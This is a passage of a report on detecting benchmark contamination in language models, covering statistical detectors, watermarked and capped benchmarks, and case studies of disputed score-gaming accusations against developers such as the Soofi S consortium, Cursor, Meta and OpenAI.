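Post-Hoc Dataset Inference works poorly when its generator is trained on too little text. When Zarzecki and colleagues trained the generator on 2,000 texts, a classifier could tell real endings from artificial ones with an AUC of almost 0.9, and this difference hid any sign of memorization. When they trained it on nearly the full data, which is more text than any benchmark has, the AUC fell to about 0.55 and the method's correct answers rose from 12 to 23 out of 32.

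CoDeC flagged every part of the Pile, whether or not the model had trained on it. A method that reacts to related data would be expected to do this, and the study counts CoDeC's "uncertain" verdicts as failures, so 49% is a harsh summary of its performance. Zarzecki and colleagues still find it useful for comparing many models on one dataset and looking for outliers. But CoDeC can't show whether a developer used the test questions or only the practice questions, which is usually what an accuser needs to know.

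The overall figure of 60% isn't a reliable estimate of the chance that a given verdict is right, because many of the 335 evaluations repeat the same dataset on slightly different models, and a different mix would have given a different figure. Zarzecki and colleagues also used default settings, and careful tuning might have helped. They conclude that published records of the training data are still the best basis for claims about contamination, with statistical tests as supporting evidence.

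### When a detector finds nothing

A negative result can mean that the model is clean or that the test was too weak. Shihab and colleagues work out how to tell the difference. Let m be the number of questions tested, and let e be the gap between the detector's average scores on seen and unseen questions, divided by the standard deviation for unseen ones. For a test with a 5% false alarm rate, the smallest share of leaked questions that it will detect 80% of the time is roughly

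α_min ≈ 2.5 / (e√m)

Researchers trained a small model on four copies each of 200 reading questions to measure how the gap, e, depends on the kind of leak. It was about 1.0 for exact copies, 0.7 for paraphrases and 0.44 for versions with the words in scrambled order. If the same values held for a 500-question benchmark, about 11% of the questions would have to leak word for word, or 16% as paraphrases, for the test to detect the leak. For a 100-question benchmark, the figures would be 25% word for word or 36% as paraphrases.

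When the model had trained only on the answers, the gap was indistinguishable from zero. This result comes from one small model, but it is worrying because leaked answers would inflate a score.

The formula is also optimistic for small tests. In all nine valid trials, audits of the recommended size detected the leak less than 80% of the time, and in one case only 1% of the time. Simulating the actual test in advance gave better estimates. But both methods require two comparable sets of questions, one that the model is known to have seen and one that it is known not to have seen, and outsiders generally have neither for a closed model.

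Closed models pose a further problem because users can't see their probabilities. *Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea behind CoDeC to work from the model's output alone. The method gives the model the start of a text, asks for the next token with and without related examples, and counts how often the examples turn a right prediction into a wrong one or the reverse. It needs at most 3,200 queries per dataset because it tests only informative positions. It reached an AUC of 0.95 on open models with known training data.

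The test mostly failed on commercial models. Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 usually replied as an assistant instead of continuing the text, which made their results unusable. For Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models, datasets that had very probably been in the training data scored about the same as new material from 2026. Lau and colleagues expect the signal to shrink further as models improve, because better models predict ordinary text so well that examples rarely change their answers.

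### What a flag is worth

How much a positive result means depends on how common contamination is. Suppose that 10% of models are contaminated on some benchmark, and that a detector flags 70% of the contaminated models and 20% of the clean ones. Out of 1,000 models, it will flag 70 of the 100 contaminated ones and 180 of the 900 clean ones. Only 70 of the 250 flagged models, or 28%, are really contaminated. The calculation is the same as for programs that pass an imperfect test suite, and the answer depends heavily on the rates:

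| Contaminated models | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Chance that a flagged model is contaminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70% | 20% | 28% |
| 50% | 70% | 20% | 78% |
| 10% | 70% | 1% | 89% |

The flag still raises the probability of contamination from 10% to 28%. That is a good reason to look further, but a newspaper that named every flagged company would be wrong most of the time. Reducing false alarms helps most, which is why the order test's guarantee is valuable when its assumption holds.

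Running more tests can make a false alarm more likely. If someone checks a clean model against 20 benchmarks and each test has an independent 20% chance of a false alarm, at least one test will flag the model 99% of the time. Agreement between two different detectors on the same benchmark is stronger evidence. In the first example, it would raise the probability of contamination to 58% if the detectors were independent. But real detectors are not independent, because the same difference in style can fool both.

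*Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes controlling the expected share of false identifications among all flagged texts, which is closer to what an accuser needs. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends that every audit include its false positive analysis and the data used to calibrate the detector, which readers need for the calculation above.

### Tests with a built-in alarm

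Benchmark makers can avoid much of this uncertainty by preparing before publication. The simplest precaution is a canary string, but it only shows that the model saw the page containing it, and a developer who notices the string can delete it and keep the questions.

STAMP, the method that Rastogi and colleagues propose, puts the marker into the wording of the questions. A language model rewrites each question several times. Each rewrite uses a different secret key, which determines the words that the model slightly favors. The makers pick one version at random to publish and keep the others private. To test a model later, they compute for each question

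dᵢ = perplexity(public version) − average perplexity(private versions)

where perplexity measures how unpredictable the model finds a text. If the model never saw the public version, the differences should average about zero, and a paired t-test checks whether they are below that.

This resembles the comparison with unpublished drafts, except that the same process produces all the versions and the public one is picked at random. Comparing human-written questions with machine rewrites would work less well, because a simple word-counting program could often tell the two apart.

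Rastogi and colleagues tested STAMP by further training a 1-billion-parameter model on 6.7 billion tokens that included one copy of each of four benchmarks. Each benchmark made up less than 0.001% of the text. STAMP detected all four, with p-values between 0.000007 and 0.0007. The order test had missed single copies, though in a different model. STAMP gave no false positives on models that hadn't seen the benchmarks.

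The leaks in this experiment came late in training. Detection may be harder in practice, because a model can forget test data it saw earlier. STAMP also needs token probabilities, and it can't help with benchmarks that are already public.

*CapBencher* describes a contamination test that needs only a model's scores, so it also works on closed models. Benchmark makers change each question so that it has several correct answers, then choose one at random for the answer key. For example, a question might ask the model to solve a problem and add either 1 or 2 to the result. A model that solves every problem will match the key only about half the time, so any model that scores well above 50% must have information about the key. On 500 such questions, a model that solves every problem without such information would score 60% or more only about once in 200,000 tries.

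These deliberate false rejections add noise, so the benchmark needs more questions to separate two models of similar ability. *CapBencher* reports that the changed benchmarks still rank models in the same order and that the method detected overfitting across a range of models and training methods.

The alarm can miss a contaminated model if its score without contamination would be well below the cap. Suppose a model can solve 60% of the problems, which would give it a score of 30%, but has also memorized the answer key for 30% of the questions. It gets all of the memorized questions right and matches the key on 30% of the rest, for a total of 51%. That score is 21 points too high but not significantly above the cap.

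## Accusations of gaming: confirmed, disputed and unsupported

An accusation of gaming combines two claims, that a model's score is too high and that someone raised it on purpose. These claims need different evidence. Test questions in a training set prove that the model was exposed to them, and a retest can reveal an inflated score, but neither shows what the developers intended. In most public cases so far, outsiders have established part of the accusation and had to guess at the rest.

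### GPQA questions in the Soofi S training data

In July 2026 a German consortium, funded by the federal economics ministry, released Soofi S, an open model for German and English. The consortium also published the training data, and readers soon found that it contained reworded questions from GPQA, the graduate-level science test, in both English and German. The questions were in QA-base, a small dataset that the developers used late in pretraining. Some came from GPQA-Diamond, the subset on which developers usually report scores.

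The developers confirmed the leak and explained it in a revised report, *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026). They had meant QA-base to contain only rewordings of the official practice questions from 25 benchmarks. But GPQA has no practice questions, and its whole test is on Hugging Face under the default label "train". The program that built QA-base selected data by label, so it included the test questions.

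During this late phase of training, the model's GPQA-Diamond score rose from 32.3% to 43.4%, or from 64 to 86 of the 198 questions. The developers were tracking the score but noticed nothing odd, because it rose gradually and other scores were rising too, including HumanEval, which gained 18.3 points. Droste and colleagues don't estimate how many of the 22 extra correct answers came from the leak, which would have required repeating the phase without the leaked items. QA-base made up only about 0.05% of that phase's data, but a model has less time to forget items leaked late in training.

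The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026) originally reported that Soofi S scored 9.6 points higher on GPQA-Diamond than Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, which has the same architecture, and credited the German project's choice of data. Because the Soofi S score was inflated, the comparison can't show whether the data helped. The developers have since dropped GPQA and recalculated the averages for all 16 models in their comparison, and they report that the rankings didn't change. They also withdrew a group of tests they had labeled "held-out", because it included GPQA.

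Accident is a convincing explanation here, partly because outsiders can check it. The same labeling mistake let in three other tests, TruthfulQA, BLiMP and Inverse Scaling, but the developers reported no scores on any of them, so they gained nothing from those leaks. A team that wanted to cheat would also have had little reason to publish the evidence. The developers did deliberately train on reworded practice questions for 25 benchmarks. They disclosed this from the start and compare it with what the makers of Olmo 3 and Nemotron 3 did. It is still practice for the tests, and it may raise scores more than it raises general ability.

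The developers now check each dataset against an approved list of practice material, which fixes the cause of the leak. They also screen training data for word overlap with their tests, but that would probably have missed this leak because the GPQA items were paraphrased.

According to The Decoder, the company Ellamind tested the model on private data that could not have been in its training set and confirmed the results. But Ellamind belongs to the consortium, and several of its staff helped build the model. So the exposure is certain but the size of its effect is unknown, and there is no sign that anyone intended the exposure.

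### Grok 4.5 and CursorBench

Grok 4.5's makers reported the problem themselves. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that SpaceXAI launched the model on July 8, 2026, after acquiring the coding-tool company Cursor. The two companies had trained it together. Cursor also runs CursorBench, a test of coding agents. According to Epoch AI, its tasks come from real sessions in Cursor's editor.

Cursor disclosed in a footnote to *Introducing Grok 4.5* that an earlier copy of its own code had "accidentally" entered the training data. It said this gave Grok 4.5 an advantage of unclear size on CursorBench, so it had left the benchmark out of the launch results. It also said it had removed the code from the training data for future models.

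Cursor didn't explain how the code helped. Presumably some of the tasks involve changing that code, which would make this derivative contamination, meaning that the model was trained on the material behind the tasks. The copy might also have included some of the finished changes, depending on when Cursor made it.

The company didn't always leave the score out. A caption on Cursor's product page for the model includes CursorBench among the charted results. Cursor also lists Grok 4.5 on the July version of its public leaderboard, with an asterisk and a note about the leak. The model scored 66.7% at the "High" reasoning setting, matching Claude Opus 5 at well under half the cost per task.

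Retesting Grok 4.5 on new tasks could have measured the advantage. Cursor released a new version of the test, CursorBench 4.0, in October 2026, but its leaderboard doesn't include Grok 4.5. It includes Grok 4.6, which should be free of the leaked code. If the leak had helped a lot, Grok would probably do worse against other models on the new test than on the old one. The table compares Grok's position on the two tests in percentage points, with every model at the High setting.

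| Compared with | Grok 4.5's lead, July version | Grok 4.6's lead, October version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.0 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +3.2 | +4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +9.8 | +9.6 |

Grok lost ground to one rival, gained a little on another and stayed level with the third. The comparison is crude, because the Grok models differ and the new tasks are longer, but it shows no consistent sign of a large advantage. It doesn't rule one out either, since Grok 4.6 may be a better model.

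Grok 4.5 may have gained a bigger advantage from training that nobody has described as accidental. Cursor says it trained the model on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including records of how developers and agents work in its editor. CursorBench draws its tasks from the same kind of work. Handy AI's *Model Drop* puts Grok 4.5 at 53% on DeepSWE, against 70% for Claude Fable 5. On the July CursorBench, the two models' best settings were less than 4 points apart. The smaller gap is consistent with an advantage from training on Cursor data, though two different coding tests can easily disagree for other reasons. Such training benefits Cursor users, but it makes CursorBench a poor test of Grok 4.5's general coding ability.

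Whether the leak was an accident is harder to judge than in the German case, because the training data is private and the word "accidentally" comes from Cursor itself. The company deserves some credit for disclosing a leak that outsiders could hardly have found.

### Llama 4

Critics made several different charges against Meta after it released Llama 4 in April 2025, and the evidence for them is very uneven.

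The best-supported charge concerns Chatbot Arena, where Meta entered "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", a different version from the one people could download. In a statement that Willison quotes, Arena's operators said Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customized the model for human preference. They also published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's head-to-head battles. The Decoder (2025) found that this version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons.

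When Arena rated the downloadable version, it ranked below older models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, according to AI News. Meta replied that it often experiments with variants and that it had optimized the variant Arena had first rated for conversation. That variant's name included the word "Experimental", and Arena conceded that the dispute was partly about how Meta had interpreted Arena's policy. Arena then changed the policy.

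No test answers leaked in this case, and visitors did prefer the variant's answers. The score was misleading because readers took it for the score of a different model. Private testing of many variants can raise a rating somewhat by luck, but luck would not explain a drop below much older models.

The more serious charge was that Meta had trained Llama 4 on test questions. It came from an anonymous post on a Chinese website by someone who claimed to have resigned from Meta. In the translation in Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations*, the writer alleged that company leadership "suggested" mixing test sets into the later stages of training. The post would be strong evidence of intent if authentic, but nobody has confirmed who wrote it.

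Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at Meta, denied the allegation that Meta cheated on benchmarks for Llama 4, writing, "That's simply not true and we would never do that," as quoted in AI News' *Meta Denies Llama 4 AI Benchmark Cheating Allegations*. ITPro's *Meta executive denies hyping up Llama 4 benchmark scores* treats the claim as a rumor.

Some critics pointed to an earlier Meta model. Beebom's *Meta Under Fire for Manipulating Llama 4 Benchmark* cites a study that found over half the test samples from key benchmarks in Llama 1's pretraining data. Susan Zhang, a former Meta researcher who had moved to Google DeepMind, joked that Meta should cite this "previous work". But large collections of web text often contain test questions by accident, and an older model's data is not evidence about what Meta did with Llama 4.

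Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, brought up the Llama 4 results again as he was leaving the company. Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged': Departing Meta AI Chief Confirms Llama 4 Benchmark Manipulation* reports that he told the Financial Times the results had been "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to raise its scores.

Using different variants of a model for different tests can produce a results table that no single variant could match. Suppose one variant scores 80% on coding and 60% on mathematics, while another scores 65% and 75%. Each averages 70%. A table that takes the better score on each test shows 80% and 75%, an average of 77.5%, although both scores are real. If the developer doesn't say that the scores belong to different variants, the reader will think one model achieved both.

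LeCun, a named senior insider, supports this charge but doesn't mention training on test questions. He was speaking for himself, and The Decoder describes the interview as a broad attack on Meta's AI operation by someone leaving to start his own company. Fortune (2026) writes that Meta itself later admitted using specialized, unreleased versions to raise its scores. The use of a special variant is therefore well established, but training on test questions remains denied and unproven.

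### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems with answers that a program can check. Epoch AI built it and kept most of it private. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, while earlier models had solved less than 2%. Around the same time, Epoch AI disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems for it hadn't known about the funding.

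Epoch AI acknowledged in January 2025 that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, and that Epoch should have been more open about the arrangement. Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them, and that Epoch was withholding a set of problems from OpenAI to check results independently.

Access to the test problems gives a company the opportunity to cheat, but it isn't evidence that the company did. It also creates a risk of test overfitting, even if the company keeps a promise not to train on them.

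The released o3 model scored only about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025. Differences between the tests could explain why this was lower than the result OpenAI announced in December. OpenAI released a different version of the model from the one it had announced, the two tests used different sets of problems, and OpenAI may have allowed far more computation. A better test of the charge would run one model, with one set-up, on problems that OpenAI had and on equally hard problems that it didn't have. Critics can fairly object to the secrecy, but without that comparison, the charge that o3 trained on the answers is unsupported.

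### The timing of the SWE-Bench Pro audit

OpenAI has also faced the opposite accusation, that it discredited a good test because it was losing. An article on the Chinese portal Sina, *双标?!* ("Double standard?!", 2026), reports that OpenAI published its audit of SWE-Bench Pro just after Grok 4.5 had passed GPT-5.5 on that benchmark. Commenters complained that OpenAI had relied on the benchmark while winning and blamed it after losing.

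The timing is suspicious, but the details don't fit the charge very well. Five engineers reviewed each flagged task in OpenAI's audit, for a total of 1,430 reviews, which the company can't have completed in the day or so after Grok's launch. Grok 4.5 also wasn't the first rival to get ahead of OpenAI on SWE-Bench Pro, since it trailed Claude Opus 4.8 by 4.5 points, according to Handy AI.

A weaker version of the charge could still be true. OpenAI may have decided to audit the benchmark because its models were no longer leading, or it may have finished the audit earlier and waited for a convenient week to publish it. Outsiders can't tell whether it did either, but neither would be surprising, since OpenAI has a product to sell.

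Even if OpenAI's motives were bad, a task is faulty when its instructions ask for one space and its hidden test requires two, and anyone can confirm this by reading both. The best reply to the critics is that Scale AI, which created SWE-Bench Pro and had reason to defend it, later found the same kinds of fault in its own review.

An auditor's motive matters more where readers can't check the findings themselves. Deciding whether a requirement is "reasonably inferable" from the surrounding code takes judgment, and a biased auditor could decide every close case the same way. OpenAI reports that "not broken" was not the engineers' most common verdict on any task its filter had flagged. The filter may have been very accurate, or seeing its analysis may have swayed the engineers.

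Self-interest can also affect which tests get audited. If companies look for faults only in the benchmarks they are losing, each audit may be correct while the audits together are biased, because faults that favor the leading company go unreported. The remedy is more audits by people with different interests, as happened here with OpenAI, Datacurve and Scale.

### When removing the suspect questions changes little

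A developer can answer some accusations by removing the suspect questions and scoring the models again. Anthropic reported doing this for Claude Mythos Preview, and the model kept its lead. Similarly, in the company's BrowseComp reruns, described earlier, blocking leaked answers lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by about a quarter of a point.

Rescoring the models without the flagged questions is a good answer to the charge that particular questions explain a lead. If a company flags 5% of a test's questions, those questions can account for at most 5 points of any lead, and usually much less, because the model would have solved some of them anyway. The company has to remove the same questions for every model. If it removes the ones its own model has memorized but leaves its rivals' scores unchanged, the scores will cover different questions.

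Rescoring models without the suspect questions is only as reliable as the method for finding those questions. A search for word-for-word recall will miss paraphrases and related practice problems, so a lead that survives the removal could still be partly due to contamination. Removing questions also can't correct for a company having chosen the luckiest of many versions. A surviving lead makes the accusation much less plausible, but it doesn't prove that the training data was clean.

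Droste and colleagues went further and removed a whole benchmark, GPQA. This fully resolved the concern about GPQA but didn't test the other scores, so an independent check on fresh questions would still be useful.

### Ranking the evidence

The cases in this section, together with the earlier experiments and retests, suggest a rough order of strength.

| Evidence | Example | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
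|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed training data | Reworded GPQA questions in QA-base | The model trained on test material | How much the score rose |
| Verbatim recall | Qwen2.5 completing MATH-500 questions | The model had seen the text | How the text got there, and whether recall helps in an ordinary test |
| A gap on matched new questions | Some models' lower scores on GSM1k than on GSM8K | The old score is inflated | Whether a leak, similar practice or selection caused it |
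| An odd pattern of scores | Grok 4.5 doing better on CursorBench than on DeepSWE | Someone should look further | Chance, different set-ups and real specialization |
| Reputation | Llama 1's data held against Llama 4 | Very little about the new model | Nearly everything |

The order depends somewhat on the question. For deciding whether to trust a score, a large gap on matched new questions is better evidence than a disclosed leak, because a leak may have had no effect. Someone accusing a developer of using a test needs the data or verbatim recall. The strongest case would combine a known leak with a measured drop, but neither Soofi S nor Grok 4.5 has had the retest needed to measure a drop.

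Some kinds of evidence are much stronger than others. Suppose again, as in the earlier calculation for detector flags, that 10% of models are contaminated on some test. If an odd pattern of scores appears in 60% of contaminated models and 30% of clean ones, finding that pattern raises the probability that a model is contaminated to only 18%. If half of contaminated models can recite a long test question, but only one in a thousand clean models can, a successful recitation raises the probability to 98%.

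Odd score patterns rank low as evidence of gaming because innocent causes can change scores by a large amount. Droste and colleagues first measured Soofi S at 9.8% on a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, but their software had been cutting off the model's solutions before it reached an answer. After the fix, Soofi S scored 79.4%, and Nemotron's score rose from 5.6% to 64.0%.

Companies' launch tables contain similar discrepancies. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, compared the tables that several companies published within one week. On AutomationBench, Anthropic reported 26.9% for its own Claude Opus 5, while Meta reported 50.3% for the same model. On OSWorld 2.0, Anthropic reported 75.4% for the model and Meta reported 68.3%. Meta was unlikely to be trying to make its rival look bad on AutomationBench, since it reported the higher score. Marie attributes the discrepancies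 to differences in benchmark version, agent software, tools, budgets or scoring.

Marie's main complaint is that a company may search for the best configuration for its own new model but copy its rivals' scores from older tables. This is a milder charge than cheating. Every number can be accurate and correctly sourced, but the comparison still favors the company that made the table.

An accuser could also point to Soofi S's coding scores. The model beats Nemotron on HumanEval and MBPP, two old public tests, but scores 31.0% to Nemotron's 38.1% on LBPP, a newer test designed to limit contamination. That gap could easily be chance, because LBPP has only about 160 problems and the standard error of the difference is about 5 points, treating the two scores as independent. Someone who already suspected the developers because of GPQA might still find the pattern convincing.

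None of the five kinds of evidence in the table establishes intent. Evidence of intent can come from internal messages, instructions to staff or testimony from someone involved. It can also come from a pattern that an accident would be unlikely to produce, such as a dataset containing only the tests that a company planned to advertise. The Soofi S leak had the opposite pattern. LeCun's remarks come closest to direct evidence of intent in these cases, and they concern choosing among model variants.

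### Why an innocent lab can hardly clear itself

A developer accused of training on a test has to show that the test is absent from trillions of words of training data that nobody else can see. A denial is weak evidence, because honest and dishonest companies would both issue one. The person making it may also be sincere but wrong. The Soofi S developers didn't know about their leak until outsiders told them, and if they hadn't published their data, they could have denied the leak in good faith.

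A company's report that its filter found no test questions in the training data is weak evidence against an accusation of gaming, since readers can't check how the company ran the filter. A negative result from an outside statistical detector is also weak evidence, given the error rates in the previous section. A high score on new private questions is better evidence against a charge of inflated scores, because it can show that the model has the claimed ability, which is what most users care about. But it doesn't show that the old test was absent from the training data.

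The company could let a trusted outsider search its training data under a confidentiality agreement. The search would have to cover every stage of training and look for reworded test problems as well as copies. The outsider would still depend on the company to hand over everything. This would be much better evidence than a press statement, though it wouldn't satisfy a determined critic.

Publishing training data lets outsiders check it for contamination, but it also exposes mistakes that more secretive developers can hide. Any developer who selected data by label could have included GPQA in the same way. Nicolas Flores-Herr, one of the project's advisers, told The Decoder that the incident shows the value of openness, because the community could find the problem only because the data was public. He has an interest in saying so, but he is right that known leaks are a poor measure of who has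 the cleanest data. A list of confirmed cases will overrepresent open developers because outsiders can inspect their data.

### What each mistake costs

An honest developer can lose customers and staff over a false accusation, and other developers learn to disclose less. If critics treat Soofi S as a scandal and ignore models with secret data, the next consortium will have a good reason to keep its data private. False accusations can also keep bad tests in use. If evaluators had dismissed the SWE-Bench Pro audit because of its timing, they would have kept ranking models with a benchmark in which a large share of the tasks was faulty.

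Undetected cheating harms the people who rely on the scores. A buyer may pay for a worse model, and a government office may choose one because of a score that means little. Honest developers lose sales to dishonest ones and come under pressure to copy them. If several start cheating, the benchmark stops being useful even for research.

How much evidence to demand depends on what someone plans to do with it. If p is the probability that the charge is true, acting on it has the lower expected cost when

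p > C_false / (C_false + C_missed)

where C_false is the cost of acting on a false charge and C_missed is the cost of failing to act on a true one. For a newspaper deciding whether to accuse a named company of fraud, a false charge might be four times as costly as a missed case, which gives a threshold of 80%. For a buyer deciding whether to run a private test before trusting a score, needless caution might cost a quarter as much as a bad purchase, and the threshold falls to 20%.

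These figures are only illustrative, but they show why the same evidence can justify one response and not the other. A 28% chance of contamination, as in the earlier detector example, falls between the two thresholds. A buyer can also act without deciding whether anyone cheated, because an accidental leak makes a score as unreliable as a deliberate one does.
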